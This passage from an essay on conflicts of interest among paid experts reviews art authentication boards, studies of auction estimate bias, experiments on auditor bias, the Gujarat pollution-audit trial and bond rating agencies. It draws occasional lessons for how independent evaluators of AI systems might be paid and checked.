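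But the bill as worded addresses only an authenticator's stake in the individual work. A foundation that owns thousands of pictures by an artist would seem to keep its protection when it rejects someone else's, although it may gain from the rejection. The bill would therefore not address the main conflict that Simon-Whelan complained about. Anyone drafting legal protection for AI evaluators would face a similar gap if an evaluator had a stake in a rival developer.

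### Driven out by lawsuits, or exposed by them

Many art lawyers, and the foundations themselves, blame the closings on the threat of lawsuits. They say the boards did honest work for little reward until rich owners made it too expensive. National Law Review's *New York Senate Passes Bill to Protect Art Authenticators* points out that the cost was prohibitive even for experts who won. The best evidence for this view comes from people outside the boards. Perman reports that scholars have been unwilling to say whether casts reportedly made from Degas sculptures are authentic. The lawyer Donn Zaretsky told her of an expert who believes a museum is showing a fake but is too afraid to tell the museum. Neither case seems to involve a foundation with a market to protect, so that kind of self-interest can't explain the silence.

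Dorment and other critics think the lawsuits exposed the boards as monopolies with conflicts of interest. Rehs Galleries quotes a passage according to which a more stable market would help the Warhol Foundation sell its own pictures at a good price. But keeping out fakes also stabilises a market, so the passage does not prove that anyone rejected genuine works. Rejecting one portrait would have had little effect on Warhol's prices, because his estate, according to the complaint, began with close to 100,000 works. The reversal over the Smith paintings is stronger evidence for the critics' view, because the foundation stood to gain from it directly.

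Both explanations can be true, but fear of lawsuits probably better explains why the boards closed when they did, since it also accounts for the scholars who stopped giving opinions. The critics are right that the Warhol board was badly designed, however honest its members were. One charity owned the pictures, paid the people who judged them and employed a salesman who sat in on the meetings, and outsiders couldn't read the board's reasons. The public learned how the board had handled the Smith paintings only because Simon-Whelan sued and the judge released the papers in 2011. The foundation announced in October of that year that the board would close.

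## Auction data: the value and the bias of expert opinion

Case reports and court records mostly cover works that somebody complained about. Auction records also cover ordinary sales, more than a million in one recent study. Researchers use them to measure how much buyers pay for an expert's opinion, and to test whether specialists who work for the seller's agent give biased opinions. The records provide better evidence on the first question than on the second.

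### What an attribution is worth

The Flemish painter Pieter Brueghel the Younger, who died in the 1630s, made his living by copying and varying pictures by his more famous father. He employed nine assistants, and the same composition may exist in a dozen versions by different painters. Auction houses use labels to show how closely they think each version is connected to him. The artist's name alone means the house believes he painted the work himself, which the trade calls an autograph work. "Attributed to" means he probably painted at least part of it, while "workshop of", "follower of" and "after" indicate a more distant connection.

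A painting's price can change a great deal with how the auction house labels it. In 1993 Christie's sold a *Battle between Carnival and Lent* in Amsterdam as "attributed to" Brueghel for $774,000, in 2015 dollars. In 2011 it sold the same picture in London as Brueghel's own work for $10.1 million. Sotheby's sold another version as his own work in 2000 for $624,000, then as a workshop picture in 2010 for $249,000. But market prices also changed between these sales, so a few resales cannot show how much of the difference came from the label.

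In *The effect of experts' opinion on prices of art works*, Ginsburgh, Radermecker and Tommasi (2019) studied how Klaus Ertz, an independent German art historian, changed the market's confidence in Brueghel. Ertz curated a Brueghel exhibition that toured four European cities in 1997 and 1998, and in 2000 he published a catalogue raisonné that sorted more than 1,400 pictures into genuine, doubtful and rejected. Using auction sales from 1972 to 2017, the researchers found that buyers paid roughly 60% more for autograph works after Ertz's intervention.

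They used a method called difference in differences. The average price of an autograph work rose from $510,000 before 1999 to $1.38 million afterwards, but prices might have risen without Ertz. The method therefore subtracts the price change in a comparison group, here the non-autograph works. An earlier version, Radermecker, Ginsburgh and Tommasi (2017), in *The Implicit Value of Art Experts*, sets out the calculation for 679 sales up to 2015:

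ln(price) = α + β*B* + γ*T* + δ(*B* × *T*) + controls.

*B* is 1 for autograph works and 0 for others, and *T* is 1 for sales from 1999 onwards. β measures the premium that autograph works already had before 1999, γ measures the later change that both groups shared, and δ measures the extra gain of autograph works from 1999 onwards. The controls include size, signature, subject, saleroom and year.

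The estimate of δ is 0.465, which means a 59% rise in price, or about $300,000 on the earlier average. The standard error implies a wide 95% range, from roughly 18% to 115%.

Together, the two estimates imply that an autograph work sold for about 6.3 times as much as a comparable non-autograph one before 1999, and about ten times as much afterwards. Some of that gap reflects better painting, which the controls capture only crudely. Still, a trusted expert made the autograph label more valuable, and so increased what a dishonest seller would pay for it. An expert with a share of the sale, as Berenson had, would also gain more from granting the label.

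Several other things could explain the 59% rise. The exhibition made Brueghel better known as well as better understood, and publicity may have helped his best works most, so the test cannot separate the effect of fame from that of certainty. A specialist at Christie's thought that the exhibitions probably mattered more than the catalogue, so Radermecker and colleagues put the break in 1999, before the catalogue came out. Moving the break to 1998 or 2000 gives a rise of 50% or 58% respectively, so the exact year matters little.

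The mix of works in each group may also have changed. The researchers sorted works by the auction houses' labels, not by Ertz's list. If the houses followed Ertz in moving weaker pictures out of the autograph group, the average price of the remaining works would have risen even if nobody paid more for the same picture.

The same test found no significant effect for two other painters whose catalogues Ertz had written, Jan Brueghel the Elder and Joos de Momper, both of whom already had established reputations. The 60% therefore seems to be what clarity was worth for one unusually confusing artist, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the typical value of an expert's opinion.

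The study also cannot show whether Ertz was right. He judged mainly by eye, sometimes from photographs, and published the catalogue through his own company. Buyers were paying for confidence, which an expert can provide without being accurate. Buyers sometimes pay a great deal even when they have little confidence. Monash University's *Real or fake?* reports that the *Salvator Mundi* sold as a Leonardo for $453 million in 2017, although one specialist had called it a studio work with "a little Leonardo at best".

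The Christie's specialist told the researchers that the house reaches its own conclusions and consults Ertz only about pictures it is unsure of. Ertz's opinion therefore matters most in borderline cases, where any expert is most likely to make a mistake. A house that cites an outside expert also avoids liability if the attribution turns out to be wrong.

### Whether auction houses inflate their estimates

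Unlike Ertz, an auction house's specialists work for the house, which earns commission on every sale. Before an auction, they publish a low and a high estimate of what each work will fetch. Unlike an attribution, an estimate can soon be checked, because the bidding produces a price.

Mei and Moses (2005), in *Vested Interest and Biased Price Estimates*, found that auction houses' estimates for expensive paintings were consistently too high over 30 years. Paintings with high estimates at purchase also tended to give their buyers poor returns. They concluded that the auction houses' interests affect the estimates and that some buyers are credulous.

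An earlier draft, *Are Investors Credulous?* (Mei and Moses 2002), indicates the size of the bias. In 6,114 sales from 1973 to 2002, a work with ten times the estimate of another sold for only about 9.3 times as much, so its price was about 7% lower relative to its estimate. This difference is small but statistically significant. Mei and Moses suggest that auction houses protect their reputations by giving accurate estimates overall, but exaggerate where commissions are largest.

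One test of whether estimates misled buyers relies on a change in 1973. The main New York auction houses published no estimates before that year and have published them for nearly everything since. The test compared two groups of paintings, all of which had sold three times. Paintings in the first group sold once before 1973 and twice after, and those in the second sold twice before and once after.

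| | Average return, first to second sale | Average return, second to third sale |
|---|---|---|
| One sale before 1973, two after | 10.7% (spans 1973) | 6.3% |
| Two sales before 1973, one after | 6.8% | 10.1% (spans 1973) |

Owners did best when they bought before auction houses introduced estimates and sold afterwards. This suggests that estimates pushed prices up, but it does not show that they deceived anyone.

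Gershkov and Toxvaerd (2006), in *On Seller Estimates and Buyer Returns*, showed that honest estimates and fully rational bidders would produce the same pattern. In a rising auction, the price stops when the last losing bidder drops out. Each bidder has some private information about the work, and in the model the runner-up bids as if the winner's information were no more favorable than his own, when in fact it is. If the auction house honestly publishes all the bidders' combined information, the runner-up learns this and bids higher. Prices therefore jump once, when estimates begin, and only people who bought before the jump and sold after it earn more than an ordinary return.

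The table fits this account fairly well, since returns over periods entirely after 1973 were only slightly lower than returns over periods entirely before it. But the table does not adjust for market conditions in different years, so we cannot use it to decide between the two explanations. Gershkov and Toxvaerd argue that to prove bidders gullible, one would have to show that prices react more strongly to estimates than they would if bidding were rational.

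The finding about poor later returns accounts for market movements, but it may be less dramatic than it sounds. The 2002 draft gives the example of an Old Master whose estimate roughly doubles, and puts the loss in later return at 29%. That calculation greatly overstates the size of the doubling, and the draft's own coefficient implies a loss of only about 2%. Collectors may also accept a lower return on a fashionable picture because they enjoy owning it, a possibility that Mei and Moses could not rule out.

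### Why other studies find small or downward bias

Other researchers have found that estimates are accurate or too low. One reason for the disagreement is that many works fail to sell. The seller sets a secret minimum price, called the reserve, which cannot be higher than the low estimate. If the bidding stops below the reserve, the work goes unsold.

Suppose an auction house estimates three pictures at $100,000 each, and the bidding reaches $130,000, $100,000 and $70,000. The estimates are right on average. But the third picture misses its reserve, so it doesn't sell and has no recorded price. The two recorded prices average $115,000, which makes the estimates look too low.

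McAndrew, Smith and Thompson studied 4,174 French Impressionist paintings. They found convincing evidence of bias in the auction estimates when they left out unsold works, but the bias disappeared when they added likely prices for those works, according to *Are Art Auction Estimates Biased?* by Ekelund, Jackson and Tollison.

However, leaving out unsold works cannot explain Mei and Moses's result. They too used only sold works, which should have made estimates look too low, but they still found that estimates for expensive paintings were too high. Including the unsold works would probably have strengthened their finding.

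Ekelund and colleagues corrected for unsold works in a different way and still found that estimates were too low, by roughly 20%. They studied 557 works by eight American painters of the early 20th century, 135 of which had failed to sell. They modelled each work's chance of selling and used it to adjust the comparison of prices with estimates. Estimates fell further short for more valuable pictures, the opposite of what Mei and Moses found. But the model of which works sell was statistically weak, and they had dropped nearly four-fifths of their original 2,568 works because of missing data.

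The measured bias also depends on the benchmark. Most studies compare the price with the midpoint between the low and high estimates. Kong (2019), in *Essays on Selling Mechanisms with a Focus on Auctions*, found only a small bias in 3,923 auction records of American paintings after correcting for unsold works. Kong argues that the midpoint is misleading because specialists have reason to put the low estimate closer to the price they expect. If a specialist expects $105,000 and publishes a range of $100,000 to $150,000, the midpoint of $125,000 looks like an exaggeration, even though the range would not mislead anyone who knows this custom.

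Whether auction houses' estimates appear too high or too low can depend on the choice of average. *Biased Auctioneers* (Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.2 million painting lots auctioned worldwide between 2008 and 2015. Among the works that sold, the median price was 12% below the midpoint of the house's estimate range, but the average ratio of price to midpoint was 14% above it, because a few works sold for many times their estimates. A researcher who averaged the ratios would therefore conclude that the houses estimate too low, even though a typical buyer paid less than the midpoint.

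| Study | Works | Treatment of unsold works | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Moses | 6,114 sales, mainly in New York, 1973–2002 | Left out | Slightly too high for expensive works |
| McAndrew, Smith and Thompson | 4,174 French Impressionist paintings, 1985–2001 | Included at likely prices | No bias |
| Ekelund and colleagues | 557 works by eight Americans, 1987–2008 | Statistical correction | Too low, especially for expensive works |
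| Kong | 3,923 records of American paintings, 1987–2018 | Statistical correction | Small bias |
| Aubry and colleagues | About 57,000 lots worldwide, 2015 | Included at 75% of the low estimate | Almost no link between error and price level |

Auction houses have reasons to set estimates both too high and too low. A high estimate can win a seller from a rival house and may draw higher bids from trusting buyers. A low estimate attracts more bidders and encourages the seller to accept a lower reserve, so the work is more likely to sell. If the price then exceeds the estimate, the seller may be pleased and come back. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the house, the period and how badly the house wants the picture. A single figure for the bias of all auctioneers would therefore mean little, even if the researchers agreed on how to calculate it.

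### Errors that a program can predict

Aubry and colleagues asked whether the errors in auction houses' estimates follow a pattern, rather than whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If the estimates make full use of what the specialists know, nobody should be able to predict from public information which ones will turn out too high.

A neural network trained on sales from 2008 to 2014 was used to value paintings that came up for auction in 2015. It used an image of each painting and facts such as the artist, size, materials and auction house. Its valuations explained about 74% of the variation in prices, while the auction houses' estimates explained more than 90%. The comparison favored the auction houses because their specialists could inspect a painting's condition and history, and bidders may also have been influenced by the estimates.

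The network was still useful for finding the specialists' errors. More than 45% of works went unsold when its valuation was low relative to the specialists' estimate, compared with only about 25% when it was high. So the network's valuations reflected information that the specialists had missed or ignored.

The errors also persisted. If an artist's works had sold for less than their estimates in earlier years, they tended to do so again in 2015, and houses that had set low estimates continued to do so. A version of the network trained to predict the errors directly explained 6.7% of their variation. That share is small, but none of the variation would be predictable if the specialists were accurate. The figure fell to 5.3% without the houses' current estimates and to 3.4% without the identity and location of the auction house as well, so the errors depend a good deal on the house.

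This could be strategy, with some houses deliberately setting low estimates to attract bidders. The bias that persists for particular artists across all houses looks more like a shared habit of mind, such as being slow to notice that an artist has gone out of fashion. Aubry and colleagues think both explanations probably apply, but say they cannot separate them with their data.

Over-optimistic estimates hurt sellers when their works fail to sell, but it is less certain that they also hurt buyers. Among 246 works that sold in 2015 and again within three years, those with aggressive estimates did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak.

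### When a false label pays

Auction houses judge authorship as well as price when they choose a label. *How to Deal with Misattributions in the Art Market* (Radermecker, Angelini and Marchenko, 2021) models that choice. A seller knows whether a work is autograph and can label it truthfully or not. Works labelled non-autograph sell at a standard market price, while the seller sets the price of works labelled autograph. The buyer sees the label and can pay to have the work checked before deciding.

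If checking is cheap, the buyer checks every work labelled autograph and refuses the false ones, so a seller with a workshop copy does better to label it honestly and take the lower price. If checking is expensive, the buyer relies on the label but, being unsure, will not pay more than a certain amount. A seller can then profit from a false label by keeping the price under that limit. The same limit applies to unchecked works with true labels, so it also hurts the honest seller of a real Brueghel.

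Reputation does not prevent this, since the buyer never discovers the truth. Radermecker and colleagues conclude that honesty is usually the best policy, and that cheaper information would make it so more often. This result is theoretical and uses no auction data. It also rests on the odd assumption that the buyer works out the chance that a work is genuine from its price. If a work labelled autograph is priced at ten times the standard price, the buyer believes it has a 90% chance of being genuine, however often sellers lie. A more suspicious buyer would pay less, which would make lying less profitable.

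The main conclusion does not seem to depend on that detail. Labels are most trustworthy where buyers can check them, and few customers with only black-box access to an AI model can do so.

### An estimate is about price, not authorship

Almost all the evidence of bias in this section comes from specialists' price estimates, which can be exactly right even when the attribution is false. An estimate that matched the sale price of the forged Campendonk in Cologne would have counted as accurate in all of these studies.

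Researchers can check price estimates against auction results, much as they can check bond ratings against later defaults. No such event settles who painted a picture, so a comparable study of attributions would need a large number of auction labels and a later verdict on each from someone with no stake in the sale. Schwartz's scorecard of Berenson's attributions comes closest, but it covers only one expert.

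Errors in auction estimates persist even though the sale price is known within weeks. Sincere mistakes are plausibly worse in attributions, where the truth may never be known, because specialists who never learn it cannot correct themselves. It is less clear that deliberate errors are worse too. Auction houses openly warn that their estimates are not predictions, and a low estimate is an accepted way to attract bidders, whereas a false attribution can bring a lawsuit. The size of the bias in estimates therefore cannot be used to estimate the bias in attributions or in verdicts on AI safety, which also have no sale price to test them against.

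## Experiments and natural experiments on paid auditors

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned who pays an art expert. A good test would send each of a few hundred pictures of known authorship to several experts and randomly assign either the seller or the buyer to pay for each opinion. Any consistent difference in the verdicts would then be due to who paid. Case reports and auction records cannot isolate this effect, because sellers who pay for opinions may also own worse pictures or pick more lenient experts.

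Researchers have tested other kinds of paid judges more directly. In experiments on valuing companies and measuring pollution, they randomly chose whom people worked for. Two studies of bond ratings use natural experiments, meaning real events that changed who paid a rating agency or how much competition it faced. None of this work involves paintings or AI, so its relevance depends on how similar the pressures are.

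### Experiments on private judgement

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who have taken a client's side can then judge impartially. The researchers recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a company called E-Settle, another played the seller, and each had an agent to advise them. All four read the same information about the company. The buyer and the seller each announced a valuation, and each agent either endorsed the client's figure or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price, which determined what they earned.

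Each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions asked for an impartial figure, and an agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. Bias in this private report could only reduce the agent's pay.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half of what the professors thought the company was worth. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased figures. The agents may instead have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients. This explanation isn't much more reassuring, because an art expert who has signed a letter of opinion has the same reason to stick to it.

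The form of payment made no clear difference. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a share of the client's gains, or $3 plus whatever "future business", worth up to $10, the client chose to give them. Agents on the flat fee favoured the client even though they gained nothing by it. This is decent evidence that a flat fee does not remove bias, which is a problem for AI evaluators such as Apollo Research that rule out only result-based fees. The experiment is poor evidence that a commission is no worse, because only about nine agents had each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed an effect of several million dollars.

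Another experiment, with 112 new participants, paid every agent the flat $9 and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some agents never met the client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with the client about home towns and hobbies. The private valuations were still about $5 million apart. Agents who never met the client erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment gives only weak support to the worry that auditors who befriend a company's staff will judge the company leniently.

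These agents had the job of helping one side, and auditors do not, so the bias was probably larger than it would be in a real audit. In another of the experiments, which was closer to real auditing, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

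Both clients were fictional, so a sentence on a page was enough to produce this difference. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal. But the result is barely statistically significant, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. Because the cases had no agreed answer, we also can't tell whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict.

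### Why disclosure and penalties do not solve the problem

Disclosing a conflict tells readers that an opinion may be biased, but not by how much. The experts themselves are poor judges of how large their bias is. When Moore and colleagues asked agents in the first E-Settle experiment how far their role had moved their private valuations, the sellers' agents said it had raised them by $0.9 million on average, and the buyers' agents said it had lowered them by $0.1 million. Correcting every valuation by the amount the agent reported would have shrunk the gap between the two groups only from $7.8 million to $6.7 million.

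The agents were also overconfident. In the second E-Settle experiment, 57% of them bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were. Disclosure is still worth having because it can prompt a reader to get a second opinion from someone with a different client, but it doesn't let the reader work out what an unbiased expert would have said.

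Penalties do little to prevent sincere bias either. Moore and colleagues add that a client's wishes are immediate and certain, while punishment is distant and unlikely. They think professional codes of conduct rarely help, since the usual code only tells people not to let a conflict influence them.

Their experiments did not test penalties, though, because nobody faced punishment for a bad valuation. The reward for accuracy was also only $3, and agents might have tried harder for $3,000. The argument against penalties therefore rests mostly on the finding that the agents underestimated their bias. It seems right about bias that auditors don't fully recognize, but some auditors lie knowingly, and penalties may still deter them.

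Moore and colleagues conclude that the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest may be to eliminate the allegiance to one side. For auditing, that would mean having someone other than the audited company hire and pay the auditor. A group of economists tested such an arrangement in India.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

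Nobody involved thought the audits were reliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for one, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different audit system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat that they judged subject to this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

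Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool rather than from the plant. As a back-check, staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

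Checking a fifth of the readings can deter a good deal of cheating. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, there is an 89% chance that at least one is measured again (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They then had two readings for the same chimney or waste pipe in both groups, one from the auditor and one from a college with no client to please.

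Under the old system, the auditors' readings differed greatly from the back-checks. For dust in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
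| Back-check dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row gives the main result. Across all pollutants at the old-system plants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limit, but auditors reported about 84%, an excess of 28.8 points. At the new-system plants the excess was 5.4 points. The difference in differences, calculated as in the Brueghel study, is 5.4 − 28.8 = −23.4 points, a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. The calculation needs the back-checks because a plant that expects an honest audit may clean up beforehand, which would change the auditor's readings even if the auditor had become no more honest.

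Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's readings under each system. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the back-checks, gives a result in the same direction but is too imprecise to add much.

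### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the new-system plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% cut in emissions. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

The evidence for the fall in pollution is less solid than the result about honesty. The fall was almost entirely in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affect the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the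 extreme readings were real, such as those plants' records of past violations.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up in response to honest reports, probably because the regulator was more likely to punish them severely. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%. An accurate report on an AI system would similarly do little to change a developer's behaviour if no customer, insurer or government acted on it.

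Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs an extra $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They say these figures rest on strong assumptions, but the reform would still be worthwhile even if the benefit were much lower than they estimate.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, central payment, back-checks or pay for accuracy. The researchers thought they had too few plants to test each part separately.

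They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency, even if they were paid from a central pool. If nobody checked the auditors, a plant could bribe whichever one it was assigned. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to invent the readings. This argument is sensible, but the trial did not test it.

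Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the new-system plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Nothing comparable happened at the other plants. However, the researchers also showed the auditors how the accuracy formula applied to their first-year readings, so the jump may partly reflect auditors learning that their accuracy was being measured.

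The evidence on back-checks alone is thinner. When the colleges made surprise visits to old-system plants, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at those plants. Duflo and colleagues think the auditors realised that anyone might now check them, but they call the evidence tentative.

The results rule out one way that higher pay alone could explain the improvement. If extra income allowed a firm to do better work, the firm would have improved at all its plants, and it did not. Higher pay could still have helped in combination with back-checks, by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator dropped them.

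The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubts that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen and paid by the plants, and calls the old system a "disingenuous" baseline. The blogger adds that randomly assigned audits were already common in some Indian states for small public works such as school buildings. The criticism has some force, because an audit market in which reports sell for less than the measurements cost has a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect an 80% fall in false reports elsewhere. But the trial measured how bad the old system was, which the regulator could only have guessed before, and the blogger accepts that it helped to overcome resistance to reform.

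Another limit is that much of the misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, whereas the agents in the E-Settle experiments seem to have believed their valuations. Better incentives can stop deliberate lying without removing sincere bias. Random assignment and central payment should help with both because they weaken the auditor's tie to the client. Back-checks should also help with both.

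### What Gujarat adopted

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the audits existed by court order, so any change needed the court's approval, which came only in 2015. The regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for the trial.

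J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, according to 3ie, officials were only scrutinising the reports, and nobody was returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have delayed the repeat measurements. 3ie was a funder of the trial and had an interest in reporting success, which makes its account of a partial failure more believable.

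Gujarat left out the back-checks, so the system it adopted differs from the one Duflo and colleagues tested. If they are right that the parts of their system depend on one another, this omission could undo much of the benefit, though we can't estimate how much from the trial. A plant can still try to bribe an auditor it did not choose.

Other states didn't follow, although national bodies praised the scheme. The regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but made no changes, and as of 2019 their rules still let companies certify their own compliance. Neither state had a system of third-party auditors to build on.

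### When a rating agency began charging issuers

Standard & Poor's (S&P), an American rating agency, used to charge investors for its bond ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the bonds' issuers instead. Its main rival, Moody's, had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates to test whether the source of payment affected the ratings.

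Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, so differences between bonds can't explain the gap in ratings. Before 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. They estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

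S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too, so this pattern makes it more likely that the fees were responsible.

But the study compares S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with issuers' actual credit risk. If S&P had been too harsh while investors were paying, its ratings might have become more accurate when issuers began to pay, even if the reason was commercial. The study shows that the payer affected the ratings, which is what matters for judging a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show which payer got more accurate ones.

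Investors also have a stake in the ratings they pay for. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tends to upgrade bonds that offer higher interest. Regulations often require financial firms to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a firm that wants a risky, high-paying bond benefits from a generous rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that a client's position biased the ratings that participants gave, though less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

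The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and argues that letting issuers pay for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is weak evidence against inflated ratings, because an agency that raised every rating by one step would still rank the bonds in the right order.

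Changing who pays therefore replaces one bias with another unless the new payer mainly wants accuracy. The central pool in Gujarat avoided this problem better than investor-paid agencies do because it had no stake in whether a particular plant passed.

### When a third agency entered the market

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a smaller agency, Fitch, began to compete seriously with Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in the main transport industries. This variation let Becker and Milbourn test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed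 more in industries where Fitch gained more market share.

The study found that the older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step rise, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. Comparing each company only with itself over time gave a figure closer to one in nine, with weaker statistical evidence. The older agencies' ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

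More strikingly, ratings predicted default less well when Fitch's share was high. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safer "investment grade", but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. If that is right, competition made ratings much less informative for investors.

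Opinion shopping probably doesn't explain this. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot hide a bad rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think competition instead reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, as the economic models predict.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, though, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were about to change for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well where competition was high, so those industries had not become harder to judge. They also got similar results when they predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares, which predate most of that growth.

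Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's market share and found it unrelated to the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved features of each industry. Becker and Milbourn had removed lasting differences between industries, but this would not account for unobserved changes that happened to coincide with Fitch's growth. Since the two studies disagree about the same event, it would be unwise to base a policy for AI evaluators on either.

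Results from other markets are mixed too. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative, and evidence that competition improves stock analysts' forecasts. One difference they note is that analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right, whereas a corporate bond may not mature for ten or twenty years. Competition may well improve accuracy only where mistakes come to light quickly, which is not the case for many claims about AI safety.

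### Applying these methods to AI evaluators

The Gujarat trial had 473 plants, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a trial that randomly assigned whole companies to different audit systems would tell us very little. Suppose a government randomly put three of six developers under a new audit system, and evaluators then reported more accurately on all three than on any of the others. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so chance alone would produce even this perfect result one time in 20.

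A trial could get a larger sample by randomising units smaller than companies, such as individual tests. If evaluators ran 200 tests in a year, a second team could repeat 40 of them, chosen at random, the same share as in Gujarat. That would show how often the reported results were wrong, and evaluators who knew about the repeats would have reason to be careful. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same access to it, and developers currently decide whether to provide them.

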